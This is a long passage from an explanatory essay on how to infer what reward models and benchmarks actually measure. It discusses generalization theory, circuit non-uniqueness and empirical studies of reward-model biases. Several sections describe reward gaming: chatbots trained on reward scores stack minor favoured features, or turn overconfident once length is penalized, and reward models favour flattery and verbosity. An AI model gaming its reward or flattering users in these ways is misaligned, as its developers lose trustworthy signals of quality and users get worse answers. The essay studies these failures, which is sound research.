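According to classical learning theory, a network will do about as well on new cases as on its training cases if the class of functions it chooses from is simple enough. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) that this cannot be why large networks succeed. They trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the networks again.

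A network with about 1.6 million parameters learned its whole training set when given the true labels, and it classified 86% of new photographs correctly. When trained on random labels, it again learned the whole training set but got only 10% of new photographs right, which is no better than guessing. In a larger experiment with more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the network still learned 95.2% of the random labels. Networks also fitted labels attached to random pixels.

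The network learned the random labels, so the functions that training can reach are not a simple class. This rules out the defence that a network can represent many functions but training reaches only the simple ones. It also means that the classical bound on the gap between training and test accuracy is too loose to guarantee anything. Explicit penalties on complexity don't save the classical account either. The network reached 86% test accuracy without them, and adding them along with altered copies of the photographs raised it only to 89%.

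Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n examples described by d numbers each. For 100,000 examples described by 4,000 numbers each, that is 204,000 parameters, a tiny fraction of what a large reward model has.

These results weaken the fit premise when the observed scores come from the training pairs. A network that can learn random labels would have matched the raters' choices whatever they were, so the match is almost no evidence of what the network learned. That evidence has to come from pairs kept out of training.

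Statisticians used to expect a model that fit noisy data perfectly to predict badly. Large networks often fit such data perfectly and still predict well, which researchers call benign interpolation. Suppose random slips reverse 25% of raters' choices. A reward model that fits every training pair has a training accuracy of 100%, but no model can predict more than 75% of the raters' choices on new pairs. The gap between training accuracy and accuracy on new pairs will therefore be at least 25 points however many comparisons the developer collects, so nobody can prove that it is small.

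### A preference without a theorem

If many functions fit the training data perfectly, something about training must select one. Several researchers say it selects a simple one. Mikhail Belkin proposes that good methods pick the smoothest function that fits, and calls this "a very pure form of Occam's razor". Wilson instead judges simplicity by the length of a function's description, as do Mingard and colleagues.

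Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, argue that these explanations have a gap. They all identify a bias in training, describe it as a bias toward simplicity, and then assume that such a bias leads to good predictions. The first step has solid support in some cases. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that the standard training method finds the perfect fit with the smallest weights. But no theorem supports the last step, and Sterkenburg and colleagues think the explanations now rely on the word "simplicity" instead. The classical theorems link good predictions to simple classes of functions, whereas the new explanations concern simple individual functions, and how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it.

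They consider three ways to fill the gap. The first is to say that the world is simple, but this is a very strong assumption, and anyone who infers it from the success of machine learning can't then use it to explain that success. The second is to say that people make the data simple when they collect and organize them. The third is to look for facts about a particular field, as Batterman and Woodward do when they attribute success with photographs to statistical regularities that real images share.

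The second suggestion fits reward models well. Developers choose the prompts, write instructions for raters and often drop pairs on which raters disagree. A simple rule may fit the remaining pairs partly because developers removed the ones it didn't fit, as with the 20 pairs discarded as noise. This would explain accurate predictions on pairs filtered the same way, but nobody has filtered the answers a chatbot produces in training.

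### A guarantee for models that compress

Wilson's paper contains the best reply, a theorem that applies to a single trained model. Before seeing the data, assign each possible function h a probability P(h). Then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where n is the number of independent training cases. If P(h) is higher for functions with short descriptions, a model that compresses to C bits has ln(1/P(h)) of at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula. Lotfi and colleagues used a bound of this family to show, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of parameters would misclassify at most 16.6% of CIFAR-10 photographs.

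For a reward model trained on a million comparisons, with δ at 5%, the formula gives:

| Size of the compressed model | Largest gap between training error and new error |
|---|---|
| 16 gigabytes (8 billion parameters, uncompressed) | No guarantee |
| 20 kilobytes | 24 percentage points |
| 900 bytes | 5 percentage points |

No one could compress a whole language model into 900 bytes, but the compressed file needs to describe only what changed when the base model became a reward model. The theorem allows any P chosen before seeing the comparisons, so the developer can treat the base model as given, as long as its training didn't include those comparisons.

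Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such bounds are tight only when the functions that fit the data are compressible, and that this is an assumption about the problem. The theorem also holds for any P, including one that gives more weight to long, convoluted programs, much as the counting argument worked for prime-numbered programs. Wilson's reply therefore partly succeeds. The theorem does apply to individual models, and a developer can check a particular model's compressed size without assuming that the world is simple. But the guarantee comes from having given the function high weight in advance, whether or not the function is simple.

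Like the classical guarantees, even a tight bound would not establish what the model measures. If two 900-byte changes to a model fit the training pairs equally well, they get the same guarantee, even if one makes the model reward length and the other makes it reward correctness.

### When no short sentence is true

"Rewards correctness" and "rewards length" each name one property, but a large reward model may add up hundreds of features that each slightly predict the raters' choices. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* describes a 2025 method that breaks a reward model's internal state into separate features and computes the score from them. The features are numbered into the tens of thousands. One feature, which responds to offers of guidance and support, has a weight of only 0.00036, though its effect also depends on how strongly it responds.

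The mix of qualities a reward model relies on can also vary from one pair of answers to the next. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) estimates which qualities, such as harmlessness, matter to the score for each pair. *RewardExplainer* (2026) traces preferences to specific behaviors, including giving correct facts, using an explicit structure and adding supporting details. In its examples, adding any of these behaviors to an answer raised the score, and removing it lowered the score. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) divides scores among many features, including an answer's complexity and emotional tone.

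People's own ratings are hard to summarize too. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reports that an answer's position and the model that wrote it accounted for 19.5% of the variation in people's ratings within a conversation. Adding all the measured features of the text, of which length had the strongest association with ratings, raised this only to 25.6%. Some of the remaining variation is surely noise, but a reward model that learns to predict any of it must use something the researchers didn't include.

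This is a problem for the reliance premise. Suppose a developer knows that correctness affects a model's scores, and that other features, such as headings, politeness and a confident tone, each have an independent 5% chance of having a noticeable effect. The simplest hypothesis is that only correctness matters. A typical rival is that only correctness and headings matter.

| Other features that might matter | Only correctness matters | Only correctness and headings matter |
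|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 3.2% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| 200 | 0.0035% | 0.00018% |

In every row, the simplest hypothesis is 19 times as likely as this rival, and no other combination of features is more likely. The ranking and truth premises therefore hold. But with 50 possible features, the simplest hypothesis is more than 92% likely to be false, and with 200 it is almost certainly false.

The description "mostly rewards correctness" is often good enough for ordinary answers, but it can fail for the answers a chatbot learns to produce when trained on the reward model's scores. Suppose correctness is worth 2 points, and 100 other features are worth 0.1 points each and are equally likely to favor either answer in a pair. The small effects mostly cancel, so in the pairs a developer tests, the correct answer gets the higher score about 97% of the time. But the chatbot can learn to produce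 all 100 features at once, and a wrong answer with all of them in its favor beats a correct answer by 8 points.

### Running the same model again

None of this makes it impossible to find out what a reward model does. Quine's claim about rival theories concerned our whole theory of the world. Even if that theory has a rival that no evidence could rule out, both may give the same answer to a narrow question, such as whether adding a heading to these 5,000 answers raises this model's average score. Newton's physics, for example, leaves open whether the universe is at rest or moving steadily, but the effect of headings on scores is the same either way.

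A developer can give a reward model the same answer with and without a heading while keeping the model's weights fixed, whereas a physicist can't restart the universe with one detail changed. The developer can also easily test for the grue-like rule that switches from correctness to length at 500 words, by scoring some 600-word answers. Even the amount b(x), which raters' comparisons leave open, is fixed in a finished model, because the network gives each answer a definite score that anyone can read. Duhem's problem remains, since adding a heading may also make the answer clearer, but the developer knows that the model didn't change between tests.

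Access to a model's internals allows further tests. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) looked for neurons that mattered when a small language model answered questions about capital cities. Switching off 12 selected neurons reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while switching off random neurons had almost no effect. The simplest explanation is that the 12 neurons carry information about the capital in question, but a second test gave evidence against this. Replacing their values with those from questions about other capitals barely changed the preference. The values were nearly the same for every question, so although the model depended on the neurons, it apparently didn't use them to tell one capital from another.

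Developers can test a reward model on only a minute fraction of its possible inputs, so they could miss a rule that few answers trigger. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of 200 tokens. Developers hope that understanding how the model computes its scores will let them predict the scores of answers they haven't tried.

### Several explanations of one network

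One network can have many internal explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every circuit, meaning every part that could work on its own. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched the neurons' activity. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 readings, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

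They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two different algorithms for XOR and searching the network for places where changing a neuron's activity had the effect the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, with 159 different placements in all. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the first method rose from 38 to 910,000.

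Méloux and colleagues considered choosing the explanation with the fewest parts, but in their experiments this didn't narrow the choice to one. They also doubt that having one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different account of how a network works. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, so real models, which do many things, might have fewer. The researchers say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

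So far, non-uniqueness has not disappeared in larger models. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2, an early language model, on the task of working out which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. They found two sub-networks that each did the task perfectly but shared only 4.1% of their combined connections. Across 20 searches designed to avoid earlier solutions, the sub-networks used 7,382 connections in total and had only 11 in common. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports signs of the same non-uniqueness in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

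Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a network contains several circuits that all reproduce its behavior on a task but share few connections. The idea is that a set of connections affects the output through the sum of its members' contributions. If there are just 40 connections, each contributing between 0 and 1, they form about 1.1 trillion subsets, but the sums all lie between 0 and 40. If we round each sum to the nearest thousandth, an average of about 27 million subsets share each value. GPT-2 has about 32,500 connections by the paper's count, so very different subsets are bound to have nearly the same effect.

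Two different circuits may carry out the same computation in different places, in which case they are not rival explanations. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) mentions a study that found such circuits, but the circuits in the paper's own experiments were not functionally interchangeable. In a second experiment, on two-step riddles, Yavuz found that changing 12 neurons switched the preferred answer in 28 cases across three models. In 17 of those cases, two groups with no neurons in common could each switch the answer alone. In the other 11, all the groups that worked overlapped. Alternative groups were more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was lower.

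The circuits researchers find also depend on the size of the components they study. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that circuits made of large components are similar across examples of the same task, but also across unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons differ between tasks, but also between examples of the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model may use different mechanisms for different examples of one task. If so, a reward model could favor correct answers in history and arithmetic for different reasons, and evidence about how it scores one subject would be a poor guide to how it scores the other.

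Looking inside a network also requires auxiliary assumptions. To test whether a network runs a certain algorithm, researchers use a map that translates the network's internal states into the algorithm's steps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any network matches any algorithm. On the same task about people in a sentence, they obtained a perfect match using language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, so the match came entirely from the map. Allowing only simple, linear maps prevents this, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they store some of it in other ways. An analyst who looks inside the model to avoid relying on simplicity may therefore still rely on it to choose the map.

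How much this ambiguity matters depends on the explanation's use. All 45,500 explanations of the XOR network agree about its output for each of the four possible pairs of inputs, so by Skalse and colleagues' test the ambiguity is harmless to someone who only wants to know what the network computes. A developer wants an explanation of a reward model because nobody can try all the inputs. Two explanations that agree on every tested answer may predict different scores for an untested answer.

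### Equal training performance, different rules

Developers choose data and a training procedure, and rarely choose between two finished networks whose inner workings they understand. Many networks would do equally well on the same data. For example, reward models trained with different random seeds scored new answers differently. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that such networks can solve the training problem in different ways and so behave differently elsewhere, and that ordinary testing is therefore insufficient for safety.

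They draw on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how a Bayesian learner chooses among regions of possible weights. For n training cases, the theory gives each region a cost of roughly

nℓ + λ ln n,

where ℓ is the region's average loss and λ measures its complexity. The learner favors the region with the lowest cost. Suppose an unintended rule has a loss 0.001 higher than the intended one, but a λ that is lower by 50. The learner favors the unintended rule until there are about 671,000 training cases. If the losses are equal, it favors the rule with the lower λ however many cases there are, and more data only strengthen the preference.

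There are two reasons to be cautious about applying the formula to a large reward model. First, developers don't train networks by Bayesian inference, although experiments suggest that the theory is a useful guide to ordinary training. Second, the formula is exact only as n grows without limit. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a forum post by a sympathetic critic, points out that in the worst case, guaranteeing the formula's accuracy could take a number of samples exponential in some power of the number of parameters. No data set could come close to that size for a model with billions of parameters. The formula may still work well in practice, but developers would have to establish that by experiment.

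## Experiments on what reward models respond to

To tell which of two hypotheses about a reward model is right, researchers need answers for which the hypotheses predict different scores. They can write such answers, find them in existing data or search for them by computer. They can also study the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes when scoring an answer. Each method depends on an assumption that researchers can't check from the scores alone.

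| Method | Use in the example of correctness and length | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled edit | Pad an answer and score both versions | The edit changed only the length |
| Test set that breaks a correlation | Score pairs in which the wrong answer is longer | These pairs don't differ from ordinary ones in some other way that matters |
| Probe or sparse autoencoder | Look for correctness in the activations | The model uses what the researcher finds there |
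| Search for extreme scores | Find the answers with the highest and lowest scores | The extremes reveal something about answers a chatbot would write |

### Editing one feature at a time

A correlation in the training data shows only that a model could have learned a shortcut. In MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, the word "never" is a strong sign that two sentences contradict each other. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested whether trained models use such signs. One language model proposed surface patterns, and the researchers kept those that reliably predicted a label. Another language model then removed each pattern from real examples without changing their meaning. This shifted the predictions of BERT, an early language model, for nine of ten patterns, but those of RoBERTa, a similar model with the same training examples, for only six. In a separate test on judging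 sentiment, none of the patterns passed. These models classify text and are not reward models. Ravuru and Srivastava also found suspicious correlations in the RewardBench 2 data, but did not edit examples to test whether any reward model relies on them.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used edits of this kind to test how reward models respond to five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other so that any traces of rewriting would appear on both sides. Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice was the standard for evaluating four reward models, all trained on the same data.

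The reward models preferred the answer with more structure in 89.5% of pairs. People liked structure about as much, so this preference alone does not show a bias. The models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs, which fits the hypothesis that they reward what people prefer. For jargon and vagueness, the hypothesis did worse than chance, because the models disagreed with people on more than half the pairs.

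Sycophancy is harder to interpret. The models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did, but their choices differed from the majority's in roughly 40% of the pairs, which comparing only the averages would not show. It is also unclear whether developers should want the models to match people, who chose the flattering answer about half the time, or to choose it less often. Three chatbots that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested as judges were much worse by either standard, choosing the flattering answer in roughly 75% to 85% of cases.

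An edit could change more than the feature it targeted. In the paper's example of a length edit, a short sentence about exercise gains a mention of jogging and cycling, a recommended 30 minutes a day and a remark about cortisol. This adds detail and jargon as well as words. The human judgments partly solve this problem because people saw the same pairs and could also have rewarded the extra detail if it made the answer better. The models' disagreement with people is therefore better evidence of a bias than the fact that the models preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs.

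The training data seems to be part of the cause. When only one of two answers contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time, and when only one was structured, they had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The models apparently turned some slight preferences in the data into strong ones. Across the edited pairs, having more of a feature had an average correlation of 0.36 with the model's preference and −0.12 with people's.

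Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the models with extra pairs in which the losing answer had one of the features. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose by 4.7 points for structure and 3.8 for sycophancy, because the models had not been favoring those two more than people did. The average score on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, barely changed, so no one could have told the old models from the new ones by that score alone.

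### Deleting the question

A reward model for mathematics should judge whether a solution answers the question, so it should need to see the question. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing the question from the reward model's input. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, a reward model picked one, and the researchers counted how often the pick was correct. The table gives averages over four mathematics tests. A small Skywork reward model chose among 16 solutions, and a larger Llama-based one chose among eight solutions from a weaker solver.

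| What the reward model saw | Skywork model's picks | Llama model's picks |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions with their own question | 66.5% | 35.2% |
| Solutions without a question | 66.1% | 32.2% |
| Solutions with some other question | 65.4% | 24.0% |
| (Solver alone, no reward model) | 64.4% | 24.8% |

Without the question, the Skywork model did almost as well as before, though it had added only 2.1 points with the question. The Llama model kept 7.4 points of its 10.4-point gain. These results refute the hypothesis that the models need the question to judge a solution. Xu and colleagues go further and conclude that reward models mostly check whether a solution is internally consistent, and understand little of the problem.

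The third row of the table counts against that stronger conclusion. When the Llama model was given the wrong question, its whole gain disappeared, so it does compare the solution with the question when it has one. In a related test on simple word problems, changing the numbers in the question disturbed a Skywork model's scores more than deleting the question did. A good judge also may not need the question, since solutions usually repeat the numbers they use, and a teacher could mark many of them without the exam paper.

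The two remaining hypotheses are that the models measure correctness and that they measure whether a solution is coherent and fits the question. Scoring a coherent solution to the right problem that contains one arithmetic error would distinguish them. The first row is some evidence for the correctness hypothesis, because all eight candidates were attempts at the same question, and the Llama model's choices among them raised accuracy from 24.8% to 35.2%.

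### Good answers or familiar authors?

Some features, such as a chatbot's style, are difficult to edit. In the PRISM data set, people scored answers from 21 chatbots, each with its own style. A reward model trained on these scores could learn what makes an answer good, or it could learn to recognize the chatbots that people like.

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* measures how far a reward model memorizes individual pairs of answers in its training data. The researchers trained a model 25 times on parts of PRISM, leaving each pair out of five of the runs. If the model gives the preferred answer a 90% chance of winning when trained on the pair and a 60% chance when trained without it, the difference of 30 points measures how far the model has memorized that pair. The researchers repeated this with a second data set, then estimated which features of the answers and of the data collection were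 associated with memorization.

In PRISM, the identity of the chatbots was one of the strongest factors. When people rejected an answer from a chatbot they usually liked, the reward models tended to do badly on the pair unless it was in their training data. In the second data set, all the answers to a prompt came from the same chatbot, so a preference among chatbots could not help the reward models choose between them. The reward models did worse in this data set on new pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all these people had joined in a second round of recruitment, and the researchers found no difference in their English or in the topics they discussed. The reward models also tended to score the longer answer higher, and got the exceptions right only by memorizing them.

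These results refute the hypothesis that the models learned only general rules about quality. They don't prove that the models recognize authors, because popular chatbots presumably write better answers on average, and a model could be responding to that. The paper describes its findings as associations, not causes. The features it measured explained about half the variation in the models' performance on unseen PRISM pairs and 38% in the other data set, so unmeasured features may also matter. The main experiments used small models with about a billion parameters, though a reduced version with a larger model led to the same conclusions. A more decisive test would exclude all of certain chatbots' answers from the training data, as the paper recommends for benchmarks, and check whether the reward model can still judge those chatbots' answers.

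### What a model encodes and what it scores by

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property off a model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the model encodes the property, but it may not use it. Suppose that a reward model's activations contain both the number of words in an answer and whether the answer is correct (1 or 0), and that its last layer computes

score = 0.01 × words + 0 × correctness.

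A probe would find correctness in the activations, but the score ignores it.

ArmoRM, an open reward model, seems to avoid this difficulty because its score is made up of labeled parts. Its 19 "heads", with names such as helpfulness, safety and verbosity, each compute a number from the same activations. Another small network uses the prompt to set how much each head counts. One researcher did an informal audit to check whether the heads measure what they are named for.

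The auditor first trained probes to predict whether an answer scored above or below the median for each of the 19 heads. Their accuracies ranged from 73.8% to 92.3%. Each head is a weighted sum of the activations, and a probe is also based on a weighted sum, so it should recover most of what the head computes. The accuracies are very little evidence that the heads are named correctly, because the probes would have done just as well if someone had shuffled the names.

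The auditor then checked how often each head gave the higher score to the answer that people had picked or graded higher. Two of the data sets led to very different results:

| Head | Anthropic's comparisons | HelpSteer2 pairs that differ mainly in the named property |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9% | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 44.5% | 64.5% |
| Coherence | 46.9% | 67.1% |
| Complexity | 38.0% | 85.7% |
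| Verbosity | 39.0% | 95.0% |

In Anthropic's data, raters had picked either the more helpful or the less harmful of two answers. In HelpSteer2, a data set from Nvidia, they had graded single answers on five properties. This let the auditor build a test set that breaks the usual correlations, from pairs with a gap of at least two points in one property and at most one point in each of the others. (The figure for complexity comes from only 35 pairs.)

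The auditor blamed the low figures on Anthropic's data, where good qualities tend to occur together, which makes it impossible to isolate the effect of any one head. That may be right for helpfulness. For verbosity, though, the first column compares the head's scores with which answer people preferred, and the second with which answer they found wordier. If raters tended to prefer the less wordy answer, a perfect measure of verbosity would score below 50% in the first column. The 39% therefore doesn't count against the label, while the 95% is good evidence for it.

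The evidence for the label "helpfulness" was weaker. On the pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness, the heads for engagement, safety, harmlessness and instruction-following all predicted people's grades better than the helpfulness head did, with accuracies of 71% or 72% compared with 67%. The evidence for the safety head was also mixed. On RewardBench, it chose the right answer in 95% of pairs about offensive requests and was at chance on one set of tricky instructions, as one would expect if it measured only safety. But it also preferred the correct solution in 81% of pairs about mathematics, which has little to do with safety. The rival hypothesis that several of these heads measure some general notion of a good answer is still plausible.

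None of this settles what ArmoRM's final score depends on, because the weights of the heads change with the prompt. To find that out, researchers have to intervene and measure how the score changes. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes editing only the last layer of a reward model so that the score relies less on a chosen attribute. The edit leaves the activations unchanged, so the model still encodes the attribute. Chatbots trained with the edited models were less wordy and less sycophantic.

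### Rewording an answer until the ranking flips

A sparse autoencoder is a network that describes a model's activations as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. These features are often easier to interpret than the raw activations. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* used dictionaries of 16,384 features to investigate why reward models give different scores to answers that mean the same thing.

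The researchers started with pairs of answers that a reward model ranked correctly. They located the words that most influenced the scores, had GPT-4o rephrase the answers at those points, and repeated this up to 15 times, stopping if the ranking flipped. For a Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, this flipped the ranking on 41% of pairs about harmlessness. Adding a warning to the better answer and an endorsement to the worse one flipped it on 36%.

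These flips count against the hypothesis that the score depends only on an answer's content, not its wording. But they are weaker evidence than they look from the percentages. The search continued until it found a failure, so 41% is not the rate at which ordinary rewording would flip a ranking. Some of the edits also changed more than the wording. One of the paper's examples is a gentle reply to somebody who drinks to feel better. The new version opens with "Wow" and calls alcohol the person's "go-to", and a human rater might well mark it down. A sentence warning that an answer may be harmful isn't neutral either.

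A classifier could distinguish the successfully reworded pairs from the originals 94.6% of the time using the dictionary features, but only 50.9% of the time, about chance, using the raw activations. The features clearly encode something about the rewording, but they may not be what flipped the ranking. To test this, the researchers suppressed the 200 features that had become most overactive. This corrected the ranking in 29.5% of the reworded pairs but made it wrong in 14.2% of the unaltered ones. Features that detect a problem very well may therefore account for only part of it.

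Another method learned a correction to the score from all the features. It repaired 81.3% of the flips caused by added phrases but only 20.5% of those caused by rewording. The added phrases seem to affect the score through a few features that a correction can target, while the effect of rewording is probably spread over many.

### The best and worst answers in the vocabulary

An edit or a probe tests an existing hypothesis, whereas a search for extreme scores can suggest new ones. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a small but complete search, in which ten open reward models each scored every token in their vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 128,000 answers for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

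The bottom of the lists was more surprising than the top. For one model it was largely slurs and words for violence, and for another from the same developer it was mostly fragments of code. Both models also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear in training mainly in answers that raters rejected as unsafe. A developer testing only for length and jargon would not have found these low scores.

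Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, even after the researchers controlled for the words' emotional tone. This effect was clear in five of the ten models for the "greatest" question and in eight for the question about the worst thing ever. It refutes the hypothesis that the scores depend only on how well a word answers the question.

But the models' scores did depend on the question. Positive words scored higher as answers to "greatest", and negative words scored higher as answers to "worst". A model that favored positive words regardless of the question would not have produced this pattern, so here the intended hypothesis explains the scores better than a simpler rival.

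The researchers compared the models with people using data from a website where 12,515 visitors had made about 1.8 million choices between things, people and ideas. The average correlation (Kendall's tau) between a reward model's ranking of these items and the visitors' ranking was 0.29, which means that the model and the visitors put about 65% of pairs in the same order, where guessing would give 50%. Two reward models put about 78% of pairs in the same order. Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first, ArmoRM ranked "Gödel, Escher, Bach" first, and another ranked "Sports bra" first. Some of the gap between models and people may be because the visitors saw pictures and answered a slightly different question.

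A chatbot is unlikely to answer a question with a scrap of code, so these extremes may never matter in training. But the researchers found similar biases when they searched longer answers. They could not search every one, so they may have missed higher and lower scores.

### When a corrected bias moves elsewhere

When a developer subtracts a length penalty from a reward model's scores and they stop rising with length, the model's length bias may not have gone, even though that is the simplest conclusion. Lamparth and colleagues show why. They trained a small chatbot on a Skywork reward model, with and without a penalty for each token in the answer. At the highest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the chatbot's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did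 not change, so a developer who used only that test would have missed the problem. Trivia accuracy did not change from its level before training in the runs without a penalty, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

The likely explanation is that the shorter answers left out expressions of doubt, which did not raise the reward model's scores. The chatbot could no longer score higher by writing more, and instead did so by sounding sure.

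Lamparth and colleagues applied a published method for removing length bias to five reward models. The average size of the correlation between score and length, measured across all the answers in a test, fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But this figure mixes answers to different prompts, and a chatbot only chooses among answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models now favored shorter answers, and in three of them this bias was larger than the original one.

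The same paper proves that no test on a fixed set of answers can rule out such outcomes. The proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test answers the same, and varies only the chatbot that the developer trains. The correction works in one case, works with a side effect in another, moves the bias to another feature in a third, and goes too far and makes the answers worse in a fourth. Every score on the fixed test is identical in all four cases, even if the test includes the true quality of each answer. None of the 30 published corrections surveyed in the paper came with the evidence needed to tell these cases apart.

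Their remedy is to let a chatbot optimize the corrected score and then examine what it writes, including features the correction didn't target. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, with two or more different chatbots. If none of these has drifted and quality has gone up, the developer has good evidence that the correction worked for those features. The bias may still have moved to a feature nobody measured.

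### Which hypothesis to test first

Developers cannot test everything, but they can legitimately use simplicity to decide what to test first. "The score depends only on correctness" is a good first hypothesis because it rules out so much. If it is true, padding an answer, adding a list or changing its tone should not affect the score, so a careful edit of any one of these kinds could refute it. A hypothesis with 50 adjustable weights rules out almost nothing until someone has measured the weights. Kelly's argument about changes of mind also supports starting with the simpler hypothesis.

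The cost of the tests matters too. Suppose a reward model has misjudged some answers, and the developer thinks that at most one of three shortcuts is to blame:

| Suspected shortcut | Probability | Time needed for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 30% | 1 hour, with a script that pads answers |
| Vagueness | 20% | 5 hours, because people have to check the edits |
| Familiar authors | 40% | 40 hours, because the model needs retraining |

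If the developer works down the table and stops on finding the culprit, the expected time is 1 + 0.7 × 5 + 0.5 × 40, or 24.5 hours. Starting with the most probable suspect takes at least 42 hours on average. In general, the quickest approach is to test suspects in descending order of probability divided by testing time. A simple hypothesis often ranks high because it is quick to test, even if it is not the most likely to be true.

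The probabilities assigned to hypotheses should reflect how easily the network can learn them rather than how briefly they can be stated in English. A language model can suggest which shortcuts to consider, as in *UNMASK*. *RewardExplainer* describes a search of this sort in which tests with edited answers eliminated all but six candidate biases, which were more specific than "length" or "confidence". Retraining on pairs aimed at these biases made three reward models more resistant to them.

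Real reward models usually have several biases at once, so a developer who finds one should keep testing. The order of the tests should depend on potential harm as well as speed. If vague answers could hurt someone, as they might in medicine, the developer should test for vagueness early even though it takes longer. If the money runs out after the tests for length and vagueness, the developer should report that nobody has tested for a bias toward familiar authors, even if the first two results seem to explain the scores.

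## What benchmark and safety-evaluation scores measure

A developer who has trained a chatbot on a reward model's scores usually judges the result by its scores on benchmarks and safety evaluations. The argument from simplicity is just as appealing for these scores. If a chatbot solves most of the problems on a math benchmark, the simplest hypothesis that fits seems to be that it is good at math, and if it refuses every harmful request in a safety test, that it is safe. Both hypotheses also cover questions that nobody has asked the chatbot.

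### Evidence of construct validity

In psychology, a construct is a property that nobody can observe directly, such as mathematical ability. Psychologists can't compare a test with the construct itself, so they compare it with other tests. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes two patterns to look for. Tests of the same construct should agree, so models that do well on one math benchmark should do well on another (convergent validity). These tests should also agree more with each other than with tests of something else (discriminant validity).

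Suppose scores on two math benchmarks have a correlation of 0.8. If each also has a correlation of 0.8 with scores on a history quiz, we have no reason to infer mathematical ability rather than a general knack for benchmarks. We would have a reason if the correlation with the quiz were only 0.3.

Correlations of this kind don't show that variations in the ability cause variations in the scores, as Borsboom and colleagues require. Scores on two math benchmarks could correlate because questions from both leaked into the same models' training data. A benchmark can also measure some ability well but poorly predict performance on practical work because its questions are contrived, a problem psychologists call a lack of ecological validity.

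### One ability or several?

Language models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Kearns discusses a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac, who found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests across 591 language models. They attributed 65.6% of the variation in scores to a single factor, which they called "Artificial General Ability".

A single factor is a very economical explanation. It implies that a model's score on test i, measured from the average and in standard units, is

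xᵢ = λᵢg + eᵢ,

where g is the model's general ability, λᵢ is how strongly the test depends on it, and eᵢ is an error specific to that test. If the errors are unrelated, the correlation between tests i and j is λᵢλⱼ. For 19 tests, 19 values of λ then account for all 171 correlations. If every λ is 0.8, every correlation is 0.64.

But the same correlations can arise without any general ability. If there are 100 unrelated skills and each test draws on a random 64 of them, two tests will share about 41 skills, which gives a correlation of 41/64, or 0.64 again.

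If an analyst uses two or more factors, the scores don't fully determine what the factors are. Suppose a test score equals 3v + m, where v is a model's verbal skill and m is its math skill. Because 3v + m = 2(v + m) + (v − m), the analyst can also say that the score depends on general skill, v + m, and on the model's verbal advantage over math, v − m. The two descriptions fit every score equally well.

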